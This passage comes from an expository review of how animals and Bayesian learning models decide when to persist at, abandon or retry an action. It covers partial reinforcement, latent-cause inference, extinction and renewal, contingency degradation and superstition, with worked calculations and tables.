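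The result also depends on the odds the animal gives to a change before it considers the pattern of rewards, which grow with the length of the sequence. Gallistel multiplied these odds by the strength of the evidence from the rewards, for animals that had received 12 or 96 rewards in training on schedules as thin as one reward in twelve trials. He found that the number of unrewarded trials needed to make a change more likely than not rose roughly in proportion to the number of trials per reward. This held whether the animal initially put the chance that its history contained a change at 50% or 10%.

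### The same regularity at the lever

The reason is easier to see with the lever agent. If we ignore the small chance of a break, each failure multiplies the odds that the lever still works by 1 − *p*. When *p* is small, *n* failures multiply the odds by about e^(−np), where *np* is the number of rewards a working lever would have delivered on average. Each missing reward therefore lowers the odds by about the same factor, however many presses a working lever usually needs to deliver one.

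Suppose that *h* is 0.01 and a press costs 0.1, as before, but that pellets get bigger as they get rarer, so that a press on a working lever always brings 0.5 on average:

| Chance that a press on a working lever pays | Short-sighted agent stops after | Omitted rewards | Forward-looking agent stops after | Omitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 failures | 4 | 14 failures | 7 |
| 0.25 | 16 failures | 4 | 27 failures | 6.8 |
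| 0.1 | 33 failures | 3.3 | 53 failures | 5.3 |

The number of failures the agent accepts roughly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, while the number of omitted rewards falls by a quarter or less. Omitted rewards fall because a longer run of presses gives the lever more chances to break. Without the bigger pellets, an agent at *p* = 0.1 would have no reason to press, since the average net gain from a press would be zero.

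A sensible agent should show the partial reinforcement extinction effect, at about the rate seen in animals. This is good evidence that animals do something like change detection, but there are several problems with drawing stronger conclusions.

The pigeons in those experiments got their food whether or not they pecked. The experimenters broke the link between a light and food, and the pecking showed only that the birds expected food. The arithmetic is the same for an action, but these experiments don't test actions directly. Gallistel also concedes that his derivation explains why the number of omitted rewards stays constant, but not why it is so large. Courville and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment that found the effect even when the two groups received rewards at the same rate over time, which seems to rule out an earlier version of the theory in which animals track rewards per minute.

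Some evidence suggests that animals keep responding after they have noticed the change. In an unpublished experiment that Gallistel reports, a lever slid out next to a food hopper ten seconds before each pellet arrived. The mice began pressing the lever and poking their noses into the hopper, although neither was necessary. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon stopped poking their noses into the hopper, but many kept pressing the lever long afterwards. The early drop in hopper pokes suggests that they detected the change quickly, so slow detection can't explain all of the pressing.

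Gallistel proposes that mice poke the hopper to collect food but press the lever to check on a source of food, and that a source that has stopped producing is worth checking now and then. The forward-looking agent makes presses that lose on average for a similar reason. But these mice could learn nothing from pressing, because the pellets had never depended on it. The explanation holds only if the mice were following a strategy that works in the wild but happened to be useless in the box, which is possible but hard to test with this experiment alone.

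### Mice and people in worlds that switch at different rates

Vertechi and colleagues have better evidence about actions, because their mice got water only by poking the active one of two ports. In a further experiment, they varied how often an active port gave water and how often it switched off. Twenty mice worked in three environments, with drop sizes chosen so that the average amount of water per visit to a port was the same in each. The last column below uses the lever formula to show how much a mouse that has just had a reward should learn from a single failure.

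| Environment | Chance of water per poke at the active port | Chance of a switch per poke | Chance that the port was still active at the failed poke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1% |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 62% |

The easy and medium environments have the same chance of reward but different switch rates, so comparing them tests the effect of believing in stability. Mice tolerated 1.61 more failures in the medium environment, where ports stayed active for longer. The hard environment switches as often as the medium one but has a lower chance of reward, and mice tolerated another 1.77 failures there. This second increase is the partial reinforcement effect again, in animals that had spent days learning each environment.

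Twenty people played the task as a video game, in which a witch shoots at either end of a castle wall to hit an enemy hiding behind one end. They tolerated 1.39 more failures in the medium game than in the easy one, and 1.48 more in the hard game than in the medium one. From the first session onwards, they also ignored the number of earlier rewards, which the mice took about six days to learn to do.

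The mice at first persisted longer after more rewards. Vertechi and colleagues take this as a sign that the mice were adding up rewards and failures without inferring anything about hidden states. That may be right, but a mouse that does not yet know how often ports switch has a good reason to persist longer after a long run of rewards, because a long run suggests that switches are rare. It should stop taking the length of the run into account only once it knows the switch rate.

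Another experiment gives their reading some support. When they used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in six trained mice, the animals again persisted longer after more rewards. Silencing a different region, the anterior cingulate cortex, made mice stay longer at a port but did not make them sensitive to the number of rewards. It seems unlikely that silencing one region for a few seconds would make a mouse forget the switch rate but leave the rest of its inference intact. It seems more likely that the mice fell back on a cruder method, although the experiment does not prove it.

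### Pigeons with a changeable past

If persistence depends on a belief about how often things change, an animal that has lived through many changes should give up sooner. Craig (2013) tested this in *A Comparison of Resistance to Extinction Following Dynamic and Static Schedules*, using pigeons that pecked keys for food. Food became available at unpredictable intervals, and the next peck collected it. In some conditions the average rate of food stayed constant, and in others it changed both within and between sessions. After each condition, Craig stopped the food and measured pecking as a share of its earlier rate.

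Most of the pigeons persisted longer after the constant schedules. Craig called this tentative support for the Bayesian account, which seems fair because the result did not hold for every bird.

A companion experiment helps to rule out the possibility that changing schedules weaken pecking in general, without affecting any belief about change. It disrupted pecking by feeding the pigeons before the session, which made them less hungry but gave them no change in the food supply to detect. This time it made no difference whether the earlier schedules had been constant or changing. A general weakness should have shown up in both tests.

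The main rival in this literature is behavioural momentum theory, on which a response persists more if the animal has received frequent rewards in the same surroundings. The theory fits results from experiments that alternate between two signalled situations, one with more frequent food than the other. Animals usually keep responding longer in the richer situation, whereas a simple change detector would stop sooner there. But when animals experience only one schedule at a time, richer schedules usually lead to less persistence, as the Bayesian account predicts. Neither theory explains both sets of results without additions, and Craig suggests that change detection might work alongside momentum.

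*Extension of Behavioral Momentum Theory to Conditions with Changing Reinforcer Rates* (Craig, 2017) found that pigeons' persistence depended mostly on recent reward rates. It also found that pigeons gave up sooner when food stopped in one signalled situation if it had already stopped in the other. Craig could fit this result within momentum theory in two ways. We should also expect it if a bird learns that keys can stop delivering food and raises its estimate of *h* for all of them.

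### Persisting without a belief about change

An agent might show the partial reinforcement effect without having any beliefs about hidden states. According to the contingent sampling account, people recall earlier occasions that resemble the present one and choose whatever worked best then.

In one test of this idea, 24 students at the Technion in Israel chose 200 times between two buttons. One button always paid 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other paid some students 9 points every time and the rest either 17 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 9. For the last 100 choices, it paid everyone 1 point every time. Students who had received the variable payoffs chose it on 6% of those last 100 choices, compared with 3% for the others.

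The best-fitting version of contingent sampling compares the last four outcomes with earlier runs of four. Someone who has always received 9 points has never seen four bad payoffs in a row, so when it happens, their only memories of what comes next are bad. Someone trained on variable payoffs has seen four bad payoffs in a row about six times, and they try again because they remember that the next payoff was 17 about half the time.

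The effect was real but tiny, and the same students had chosen the better button much less often during training (68% of the time, compared with 92%). Unlike in the lever task, the screen also showed what the unchosen button would have paid. The students could see whether a button had recovered without pressing it, so none of their persistence could have been a sensible way to gather information.

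Contingent sampling often leads to the same choices as Bayesian inference. In a world where options sometimes go bad, most long runs of failures happen because an option has gone bad, so an agent that relies on its memories of what followed such runs will usually choose correctly. A pigeon that chose this way should also give up sooner after experience with changing schedules, because most of the long runs of failures it remembered would be ones that continued. Craig's result therefore supports the claim that pigeons are sensitive to how often conditions change, but it doesn't show that they represent a hazard rate.

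### People who see change where there is none

In many laboratory tasks, people underestimate stability. The rational account of persistence would be easier to support if people and animals tended to overestimate it.

Guo and Yu (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Uncertainty-Driven Exploration in a (Perceived) Non-Stationary World*, reanalysed the choices of 21 people who had each played 128 short games. In each game, they chose repeatedly among three options that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each option's average payoff was fixed during a game, and the experimenters told the players so. Even so, a model with drifting averages described their choices better than one with fixed averages.

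That model is related to the dynamic belief model, which Yu and Cohen used in 2009 to explain similar behaviour in other tasks. The learner assumes that on each trial the true payoff rate stays the same with probability α (not the learning rate) and is otherwise redrawn at random. The probability of a redraw, 1 − α, is much like the hazard rate at the lever, and the people in these studies behaved as if it were above zero when it was zero.

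The participants may not have believed the instructions, or may have been unable to act on them. A person whose memory of each option slowly fades towards some default would make nearly the same choices, and Guo and Yu point out that the key number in their model could equally well represent how fast memory fades. The choices therefore do not establish that people hold a false belief about change.

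Pulcu and Browning found a related error in 70 people who chose between two shapes while the noise and volatility of the payoffs varied independently. Participants learned faster when volatility was high, as they should. But they did not consistently learn more slowly when noise was high, and when volatility was low, they learned faster in the noisier blocks. A Bayesian learner behaved much like the participants once Pulcu and Browning made its estimates of noise and volatility coarser, so that it sometimes confused one with the other. On this explanation, people try to take noise into account but mistake some of it for change.

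People who make this mistake will abandon a working lever too early. So if someone persists for a long time, we can't assume that they are overestimating stability, because the typical error may well be to underestimate it.

### When a belief in stability is justified

An agent needs some belief in stability to learn anything from noisy outcomes. Gallistel makes this point about his even-odds prior, under which a sequence of just two trials is as likely as not to contain a change. An animal with that prior would keep detecting changes that had not happened, because it would mistake any streak of good or bad luck for a change. This argument rules out only extreme expectations of change, and doesn't determine whether *h* should be 0.01 or 0.0001.

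A rat can estimate *h* from experience. Suppose it starts out treating every value of *h* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and its lever then survives *m* presses without breaking. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the lever breaks before the next press is 1/(*m* + 2), which is 1% after 98 presses and 0.1% after 998. A rat with a long history of successful pressing can therefore reasonably believe that its lever is reliable. But even a tenfold drop in *h* adds only a few failures to the number the rat should accept, so long training can justify a few extra presses but not hundreds.

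The calculation also assumes that the future will be like the training. A rat can learn a lot from ten thousand presses about how the lever behaves while the feeder is connected, but very little about when the experimenter will disconnect it. A rat that has been through several disconnections has much more evidence about them and should quit sooner.

Independent evidence of a belief in stability is easiest to get when researchers control an animal's past. Craig and Vertechi's team both did this, so they could predict when their animals should persist longer.

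Researchers who study people usually cannot control their subjects' histories. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* (2026) links hardship in childhood to a stronger expectation that rewards will change. The study estimates this expectation from people's choices between two coloured boxes. The expectation might have been accurate in an unpredictable home, but in a laboratory game where the same box is always the better one, it leads people to give up on that box after ordinary bad luck.

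## Hidden causes: when the old contingency may come back

A rat that has seen a lever stop working and later start again has good reason to remember what the lever used to do. The lever model with repairs captured this, but its agent knew from the start that levers have two states and how often each changes to the other. A real rat has to work out how many states there are, and it may meet one it has never seen.

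Latent-cause models describe a learner in this position. A latent cause is an unobserved condition that determines which contingencies currently hold. The learner attributes each group of trials to one cause and learns separate contingencies for each cause. If no known cause fits, it adds a new one. When the pellets stop, the learner can attribute the failures to a new cause and keep what it knows about the old one intact. If the old cause seems to be back, it can start pressing again at once.

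Most of the evidence for these models comes from Pavlovian experiments, in which an outcome follows a signal, such as a tone, regardless of what the animal does. It is therefore better evidence of what animals believe than of how they choose actions.

### How a learner sorts trials into causes

Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, give their learner a prior called the Chinese restaurant process. Imagine a restaurant with unlimited tables. Each new customer joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already sitting there, or starts a new table with a probability proportional to a constant, α. The customers are trials and the tables are causes. If the learner has seen *t* trials and attributes *N* of them to a particular cause, then for the next trial

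chance of that cause = N / (t + α)

chance of a new cause = α / (t + α)

If α is 0, the learner attributes everything to a single cause. The larger α is, the more causes it expects.

Once the learner sees the outcome, it applies Bayes' rule. Let α be 1, and take a rat that attributes all 50 of its presses so far to one cause. It started with no idea how often any cause pays, so it treated every reward rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If all 50 presses brought food, the chance of a failure under the old cause is 1/52, while under a new cause it is 1/2. When the next press fails, the probability of a new cause is

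(1/51 × 1/2) / (1/51 × 1/2 + 50/51 × 1/52) = 34%

If only 25 of the 50 presses brought food, a failure has a probability of 1/2 under either cause, so it gives the rat no evidence about which cause is active. The probability of the new cause stays at 1/51, or about 2%. The partial reinforcement effect follows the same logic.

A learner that tracks these probabilities can also change its mind about the past. In an example from Gershman and colleagues, you come home to a flooded house and assume that it has rained. Then you hear on the news that the day was exceptionally hot and dry, and you start to think it more likely that fire engines sprayed the house to put out a fire. Similarly, a rat that blamed its first failure on bad luck may decide after ten failures that the lever had already changed by the first one.

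### Why recent causes need extra weight

Suppose the rat's next ten presses all fail, and it attributes all ten to a new cause. It has now attributed 50 trials to the old cause and ten to the new one, so the prior probability that the old cause is active on the next press is 50/61, or 82%. If the old cause had always produced food, the rat should expect food with a probability of about 83%, even immediately after ten failures in a row.

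This is unreasonable because the formula takes into account how many trials each cause has produced, but not when. The rat would need another 40 failures before it considered the two causes equally likely. The formula also makes the change hard to notice. If the rat attributes the first failure to the old cause, a second failure raises the probability of a new cause to only 21%, because the rat now believes the old cause can produce failures.

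Mirea, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *The Ubiquity of Time in Latent-cause Inference*, explain that the standard prior ignores order because this makes the calculations manageable. They compare it with three priors that favour recent causes:

- The decay prior shrinks the weight of every past trial as new trials come in.
- The sticky prior adds a fixed bonus, β, to the count of whichever cause was active last.
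- The persistent prior gives the last cause a fixed probability, η, of producing the next trial too. Otherwise it draws a cause by the standard formula, which may pick the same one again.

For the rat with 50 trials under the old cause and ten under the failing one, they give these probabilities for the next press:

| Prior | Old cause | Failing cause | A further new cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 16% | 2% |
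| Decay, about a tenth of the weight lost per trial | 33% | 57% | 10% |
| Sticky, β = 50 | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Persistent, η = 0.99 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 0.02% |

The bonus in the sticky prior matters less as the counts grow, but the persistent prior favours the last cause just as strongly after a thousand trials.

Mirea and colleagues tested the four priors on 972 people, who sorted pictures of invented microbes into strains. Several microbes from one strain usually came in a row, with occasional returns to an earlier strain. For all but one participant, one of the three recency priors described the choices better than the standard prior, and the persistent prior described them best for 465 participants. However, the instructions told participants that one strain would dominate at any given time. The task also had no rewards that depended on a signal or an action, so the results are only indirect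 evidence about a rat at a lever.

### Persisting, giving up and trying again

With the persistent prior, the learner keeps inferring the same cause through a run of bad luck. If η is 0.99 and α is 1, a rat that got 50 pellets from 50 presses should consider a new cause more likely than the old one at the third failure in a row. A rat that got only 25 pellets from 50 presses should not do so until the twentieth.

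The earlier lever agent needed only six failures, because it knew exactly how often a working lever delivers a reward and expected a break once in a hundred presses. The rat with 25 pellets is unsure of the reward rate, so a long run of failures also makes it doubt that the old cause's rate was ever that high. It also puts the chance of a new cause at the next press at only about 1 in 5,100.

Once the rat is sure that the failing cause is active, it should stop pressing, but it need not stop for good. At each step there is a 1% chance of a fresh draw, and the old cause is a popular candidate. To keep things simple, suppose that the failing cause never pays, that there are no further causes, and that only presses count as trials. After *k* steps of rest, the probability that the old cause is back is

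50/60 × (1 − 0.99^k)

Suppose a press under the old cause is rewarded half the time, and each press uses up 0.1 of a reward. The short-sighted agent then presses again when the probability that the old cause is back passes 20%, which takes 28 steps. The wait gets longer as failures accumulate, because each failure raises the prior probability of the failing cause. After 50 failures the agent waits 51 steps, after 100 it waits 92, and after 200 it never tries again. An agent that also considered what later presses could earn would try again sooner. Trimmer's optimal agents also rested for longer after more failures, but because they were learning how often conditions change.

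Animals also show spontaneous recovery, in which a response that disappeared during extinction partly returns after a break, even though nothing else has happened. *The computational nature of memory modification* (Gershman, Monfils and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a prior that weights each past trial by one divided by the time since it occurred. If we again leave out further causes, this prior gives our rat's old cause a probability of 37% one step after the tenth failure. If the rat rests for 50 steps before its next press, the probability is 77%. At first the failures have more total weight because they are much more recent than the rewarded trials. After a long rest both are fairly old, so the rewarded trials have more total weight because there are more of them.

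Gershman and colleagues conclude that spontaneous recovery should never be complete, because the old cause can at most become as probable as the extinction cause. They acknowledge a few experiments in which recovery seemed complete. But by their own formula, the old cause can become more probable than the extinction cause if it has produced more trials, as it has for our rat. Their conclusion holds only if extinction lasted for at least as many trials as training.

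In Cochran and Cisler's (2019) *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, a learner that waits instead gradually comes to treat all known states as equally likely, however often each has occurred. With two states, a resting lever agent's beliefs change in the same way if breaks and repairs are equally common. Moving to new surroundings makes the learner treat the known states as equally likely immediately. It adds a new state only when the accumulated evidence against the existing ones passes a threshold.

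This learner also has much less to remember. A full Bayesian learner would have to consider every possible way of sorting its past trials, and the number of ways grows exponentially as trials accumulate. Cochran and Cisler's learner keeps only its current beliefs and estimates, which seems more plausible for a rat. In simulated Pavlovian experiments, it shows both the rapid return of fear after extinction and the partial reinforcement effect.

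### Back in the old surroundings

Time is a weak clue to which cause is active, and surroundings are often a better one. In 1979, Bouton and Bolles taught rats to fear a tone in one box, then played the tone harmlessly in a second box until the fear subsided. Rats returned to the first box feared the tone again, an effect called renewal. Fear also returned in a third box that the rats had never associated with the tone, but not in the second box.

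In the 2010 model of Gershman and colleagues, each cause has its own typical surroundings as well as its own reward rate. Suppose our rat had its 50 rewarded presses in a red box and its ten failures in a blue one, and that it would expect either colour equally under a new cause. The standard prior takes no account of time, but the colour of the box largely makes up for this. With that prior, the rat should be 97% sure that the old cause is active when it returns to the red box, but only 9% sure in the blue box.

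The model simulated a Pavlovian learner. A tone came with the outcome for 20 trials, then without it for 50 trials in a different box. The learner's expectation of the outcome came back in the first box. It also came back in an unfamiliar box, but less strongly, because that box might belong with either cause. A rat that resumed pressing in its old box for this reason would be acting on a sensible inference, even if the experimenter had disconnected that feeder too.

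Gershman and colleagues propose that damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, prevents animals from inferring new causes. Setting α to 0 in the model has this effect and eliminates renewal. One study found no renewal in rats whose hippocampus the experimenters had damaged before training, though two earlier studies that used other kinds of damage found that renewal survived. Very young rats also show no renewal if both training and extinction take place before they are about 22 days old, but they do show it if extinction comes later. The cases without renewal fit the proposal, but an animal that had trouble telling the boxes apart during extinction would probably show no renewal either.

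The model does not produce spontaneous recovery, and it produces the partial reinforcement effect only with an extra cue. Gershman and colleagues suggest that a better treatment of time would help with both, and the recency priors provide one.

### Taking the shocks away gradually

If a sudden change leads animals to infer a new cause, a gradual change should instead lead them to revise what they believe about the old one. Less of the old belief would then remain to return. Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, tested this with rats that had learned to fear a tone after three pairings with a shock.

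The next day, each rat heard the tone 24 times. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got five, at longer and longer intervals, and the reverse group got five, at shorter and shorter intervals. No group got a shock with any of the last nine tones. In one experiment, with 47 rats, the final test came 30 days later. In the other, with 32 rats, the researchers gave two shocks without the tone the day after extinction and tested the rats a day after that. The table shows the share of the tone's duration that the rats spent frozen with fear, at the end of extinction and in the final test.

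| Group | Tones that came with a shock | Test after 30 days | Test after two reminder shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 24% → 28% | 13% → 54% |
| Gradual | 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 30% → 22% | 26% → 32% |
| Reverse | 1, 6, 10, 13, 15 | 27% → 34% | 23% → 56% |

After the reminder shocks, fear came back strongly in the standard and reverse groups and hardly at all in the gradual group. The gradual and reverse groups had the same number of shocks during extinction, so the number of shocks can't explain the difference between them. The 30-day result is weaker, because the groups ended up closer together and part of the gradual group's advantage arises because it was somewhat more fearful at the end of extinction. On the day after extinction, the standard group was the least fearful of the three.

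The same reasoning implies that an agent pressing a lever for food should respond differently if the feeder fails overnight than if it slowly wears out. After a sudden failure, the agent's memory of a working lever stays intact, so it has reason to check the lever later. A gradual decline instead gives the agent reason to lower its estimate of how much food the lever delivers, and so to expect less from trying again.

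### Rewards without the signal

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, argue that animals preserve old associations without inferring hidden causes at all. On their account, an animal stores a fact about the past, namely the share of rewards that came after a given signal. It works out what to expect from the signal by Bayes' rule:

P(reward after signal) = P(signal before reward) × P(reward) / P(signal)

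During ordinary extinction there are no rewards, so P(reward) falls to zero and the animal stops responding. But its estimate of the share of rewards that followed the signal stays the same, because the animal can update it only when a reward arrives. Once rewards resume, P(reward) recovers and the response returns quickly. The association would be erased only if the animal got rewards without the signal.

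Jeong and colleagues tested this by teaching mice that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar water half the time. Mice that expected sugar licked before it arrived, but licking did not cause it to arrive. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar. A second group heard tone A without sugar, mixed with trials in which tone B still led to sugar half the time. After that, neither tone led to sugar for either group until the researchers restored the original arrangement.

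The first group began licking to tone A again within a few trials. The second took about as long as it had in original training, and seven of its 19 mice never relearned. The Bayesian latent-cause models that Jeong and colleagues simulated could not reproduce this difference, but an older model by Redish and colleagues could. In that model, the rewarded B trials make it seem that the training condition still holds, so the animal treats the failures of tone A as evidence against its old memory.

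A third group was included to distinguish between the two explanations. These mice first had five days of tone A without sugar, as the first group did, and by the end they had stopped responding to the tone. They then had days with tone B and sugar. If the mice had already attributed the failures to a new cause, their memory of tone A should have stayed intact. But they relearned tone A slowly, like the second group.

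This is strong evidence against the idea that what happens to a memory is settled during extinction, when the animal decides which cause is active, but it may not rule out every latent-cause model. In the 2010 model, each cause has its typical signals, and many days of sugar after tone B alone might make tone A seem less typical of the old cause. That might slow relearning, but it would take a simulation to find out whether the effect is large enough.

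Jeong and colleagues also reinterpret gradual extinction, suggesting that the rats learned to expect fewer shocks but kept their memory of what came before a shock. The gradual and reverse groups received the same number of shocks, which is a problem for the simplest version of this idea. But the reverse group's shocks came later on average, so an estimate of shock frequency that gave more weight to recent trials could still differ between the groups.

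The rapid return of an old response is poor evidence that an animal believes in hidden causes, because an animal that stores only the share of rewards after each signal would show the same rapid return.

### When the outcome depends on an action

In all of these experiments on fear and licking, the animal got fresh evidence without having to act. The tone came on, and the shock or sugar either followed or did not. A rat that has given up on a lever gets no such evidence until it presses again, so it has to decide whether finding out is worth the effort. A rat that freezes at a tone after a month may believe that the old danger is back, but its freezing does not show that it would make an effort to check.

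Some models apply latent causes to actions. In a model by Redish and colleagues, a simulated animal learns a separate value for pressing a lever in each state it infers. In 2013, Lloyd and Leslie published a model of choice whose prior Mirea and colleagues describe as very similar to their own persistent prior. Lloyd and Leslie compared their model with the behaviour of rats in T-mazes, where a rat chooses between two arms and the experimenter can switch which arm has the food. The model reproduces spontaneous recovery, the effects of partial reinforcement, and the overtraining reversal effect, in which rats with extra training on the first arrangement adapt *faster* when the food moves. This last effect makes sense if long, consistent success makes a failure more surprising, as it did for the rat that got 50 pellets from 50 presses.

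Lloyd and Leslie's simulated rat is not Bayes-optimal, however. It keeps only one hypothesis at a time about which context it is in. It chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a possible reward rate for each arm at random from its beliefs and going to the arm with the higher draw. Because it is uncertain about the arms, it sometimes retries one that has been failing, but it never calculates the value of the information it would gain. The model's fit to real rats' behavior suggests that they infer something like hidden contexts when they choose, but not that they retry as often as they should.

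Woods and Bouton (2007) provide some direct evidence about gradual extinction of actions. They reported that occasionally rewarding a response during extinction can slow its return when regular rewards resume, much as the theory of gradual extinction would predict. Jeong and colleagues' findings in mice suggest a different experiment with a lever. If a rat remembers what share of its pellets came after a press, failed presses alone will never remove its reason to press again, but pellets that arrive without a press should.

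## Free outcomes: why an agent that always acts cannot learn that it need not

A pellet that arrives without a press is evidence that the rat need not press, but the rat can get this evidence only when it does not press. Suppose a press brings a pellet half the time, and the feeder then starts to deliver pellets at the same rate on steps when the rat does not press. These free outcomes reduce the contingency from 0.5 to 0. A rat that presses at every step sees no change, because half of its presses still bring a pellet.

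The rat has two hypotheses to compare, that pellets require a press and that they come anyway. Under both, the chance of a pellet after a press is 0.5, so even ten thousand presses should not change how likely the rat thinks each hypothesis is. Each press would help it find out whether a lever was broken, but to learn whether pellets come anyway, it has to stop pressing and see if one arrives.

If free pellets came on half of all steps, in addition to the ones the rat earned, food would follow 75% of its presses instead of 50%. The rat would notice, but it could just as well conclude that the lever had improved. In the version of the contingency test that Manusky's team used, each press postponed the drink, which avoids this problem. A mouse that kept pressing got nothing, and it could notice that without having to stop pressing.

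### What it costs to find out

Suppose a pellet is worth 1, each press subtracts 0.1, and the rat thinks there is a 5% chance that pellets would come at the same rate without pressing. Pressing earns an average of 0.4 per step either way. Waiting for one step earns an average of 0.5 if pellets come anyway and nothing if they don't, for an expected reward of 0.025. Pausing for one step therefore lowers the rat's expected reward by 0.375.

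In return, there is a 2.5% chance that a pellet arrives during the pause. That would prove that pellets come without a press, and the rat could avoid losing 0.1 by pressing on every later step. The pause is therefore worth 0.0025 for each step that remains after it, so making up for the loss from pausing takes 150 steps. Counting the pause itself, the rat should test only if it has about 151 or more steps left.

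If *f* is the probability that pellets come anyway, the number of steps the rat needs is

8/f − 9

| Probability that pellets come anyway | Steps that must remain for one pause to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 10% | 71 |
| 5% | 151 |
| 1% | 791 |
| 0.1% | 7,991 |

The agent's prior matters far more here than in the broken lever case, because the agent gets no evidence that outcomes can come without action until it risks missing some by not acting.

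An action is harder to unlearn when the penalty for taking it is smaller. With a penalty of 0.2 per press, the rat at 5% needs 56 steps to justify a pause, but with a penalty of 0.01, it needs 1,861. With no penalty, it should never pause to test the lever, since pausing would save nothing. Even at a perfectly reliable lever, where one failure should reveal a broken link, an agent would still need 171 steps to justify a pause.

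Impatience can rule out testing. If an agent values each step at 99% of the one before, all future steps together are worth only 99 present steps to it. At 5%, it should never pause, however long the task goes on.

So far the rat has assumed that whether pellets come without pressing never changes. If it instead thinks that free pellets might begin at any time, it should grow more confident that they have begun as it keeps pressing, even though pressing gives it no evidence of this. Suppose the chance that they begin is one in a thousand per step, and that once they begin they continue. A rat that pauses every *m* steps makes about 1,000/*m* pauses before the change and loses 0.4 on each. After the change, it makes about 1.5*m* unnecessary presses before a pause brings a pellet, and loses 0.1 on each. The total loss is lowest when *m* is about 52. An agent in this situation should therefore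 pause occasionally to see what happens, even if its action has always worked.

### When the extra rewards have a cause of their own

The calculation assumes that nothing distinguishes a free pellet from an earned one. If something does, the animal may be able to tell that the extra food has a different source.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a distinguishing signal. They trained 30 mice with two odours. Odour A came on 40% of trials and was followed by water three times out of four. Odour B came on 20% of trials and was never followed by water. The other 40% of trials had neither odour nor water. The mice soon learned to lick in anticipation after odour A.

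For one group, water then began to arrive without warning on three quarters of the blank trials. Blank trials made up two thirds of the trials without odour A, so the chance of water without odour A rose from 0 to 0.5, and the contingency fell from 0.75 to 0.25. The contingency for odour A also fell to 0.25 in another group, which got the same extra water but smelled a new odour, C, before it. Over five sessions, the mice that got the extra water without warning licked less and less after odour A. The mice warned by odour C licked about as much after odour A as mice whose training had not changed. Thirst is a poor explanation for the difference, because both groups got the same amount of extra water.

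The simple contingency measure groups together all trials without odour A. A mouse that has smelled odour C can distinguish the trials with C from those with neither odour. Water never came on trials with neither odour, and compared with those trials, odour A still raised the chance of water by 0.75. Mice that got unannounced water had no cue to distinguish those trials from the others without odour A, so the extra water made odour A seem to raise the chance of water by less.

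Qian and colleagues instead explain the result by what a mouse expects just before an odour arrives. Unannounced water can come during the wait between trials, so a waiting mouse already expects some water soon, and odour A raises that expectation less. Announced water comes a few seconds after odour C, so it is further off for a waiting mouse and adds less to what it expects. In their model, the mouse is unsure whether the wait has just begun or is about to end, and its expectation depends on this belief state. The mice's licking supports the model. Mice given unannounced water stopped licking when odour B came and slowly started again, as they would if they increasingly believed that the next trial was near. Small recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, reproduced the main results after training only to predict reward.

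A further experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the delay between odour C and the water. The model of Qian and colleagues predicts that the dopamine response to odour A would shrink more when the delay is shorter. If mice simply credit the extra water to odour C, the delay should make little difference.

The result from Qian and colleagues is also relevant to the backward-looking learning that Jeong's team proposes. Jeong and others published an earlier model of this kind in 2022, and it predicted similar dopamine responses to odour A whether or not a signal came before the extra water. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of the model's settings, and none reproduced the difference they had found between the two cases.

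The task was Pavlovian, so the mice never faced the rat's problem. Trials without odour A occurred whatever the mice did, so they could learn what happened on those trials without giving anything up.

### Signalled rewards at the lever

Hammond and Weinberg reported a counterpart with actions in 1984. Rats pressed a lever less when unearned rewards reduced the contingency between pressing and reward to zero, but a signal for the unearned rewards removed this effect.

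Rats learning a new action also benefit from signals that mark free food. In Dickinson, Watt and Varga's *Context Conditioning and Free-operant Acquisition under Delayed Reinforcement*, hungry rats had to learn that a lever press brought food 32 seconds later. They learned better if they first spent time in the box with the lever withdrawn, which amounts to an enforced pause. Free food during that time reduced the benefit, but a brief sound with each free delivery improved learning. *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice* reviews earlier work in which rats learned with a 64-second delay only if they were given time in the box without the lever. It explains that the rat must distinguish the chance of food after a press from the chance of food in that box anyway, and time there without the lever is evidence about the second.

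A signal can still mislead a rat deciding whether to keep pressing. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes the usual schedule for contingency degradation, which divides the session into seconds. The first press in a second has a one in 20 chance of bringing a pellet, and a second without a press has the same chance. Pressing therefore doesn't change the rat's chance of getting a pellet in that second.

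A light that comes on just before each free pellet can make pressing seem necessary when it isn't. While the light is off, the rat gets food only by pressing. But if it stopped pressing, the light would come on more often and the rat would get just as much food. The rat can ignore the signalled pellets only if they would arrive whether or not it pressed. In Hammond and Weinberg's experiment the contingency was zero, so the rats would have lost no food by stopping. Their pressing was a mistake, though one that a sensible animal could make. To avoid it, a rat would have to notice that its own pressing makes the light come on less often.

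### Superstition in good learners

Some animals keep up actions that never had any effect. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) describe an experiment in which B. F. Skinner gave pigeons access to food for five seconds every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Nearly every bird developed a stereotyped routine. Skinner thought a bird tended to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared, which made another coincidence more likely. Staddon and Simmelhag question this explanation.

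A bird that performs such a routine before every feeding has no evidence that food would come without it. Pigeons can use such evidence when they get it. *Evolutionary Reasons For Believing In Luck* (Mills, 2011) reports that in 1977 Peter Killeen had pigeons judge whether an event was due to their own action or to chance, and they scored as well as people.

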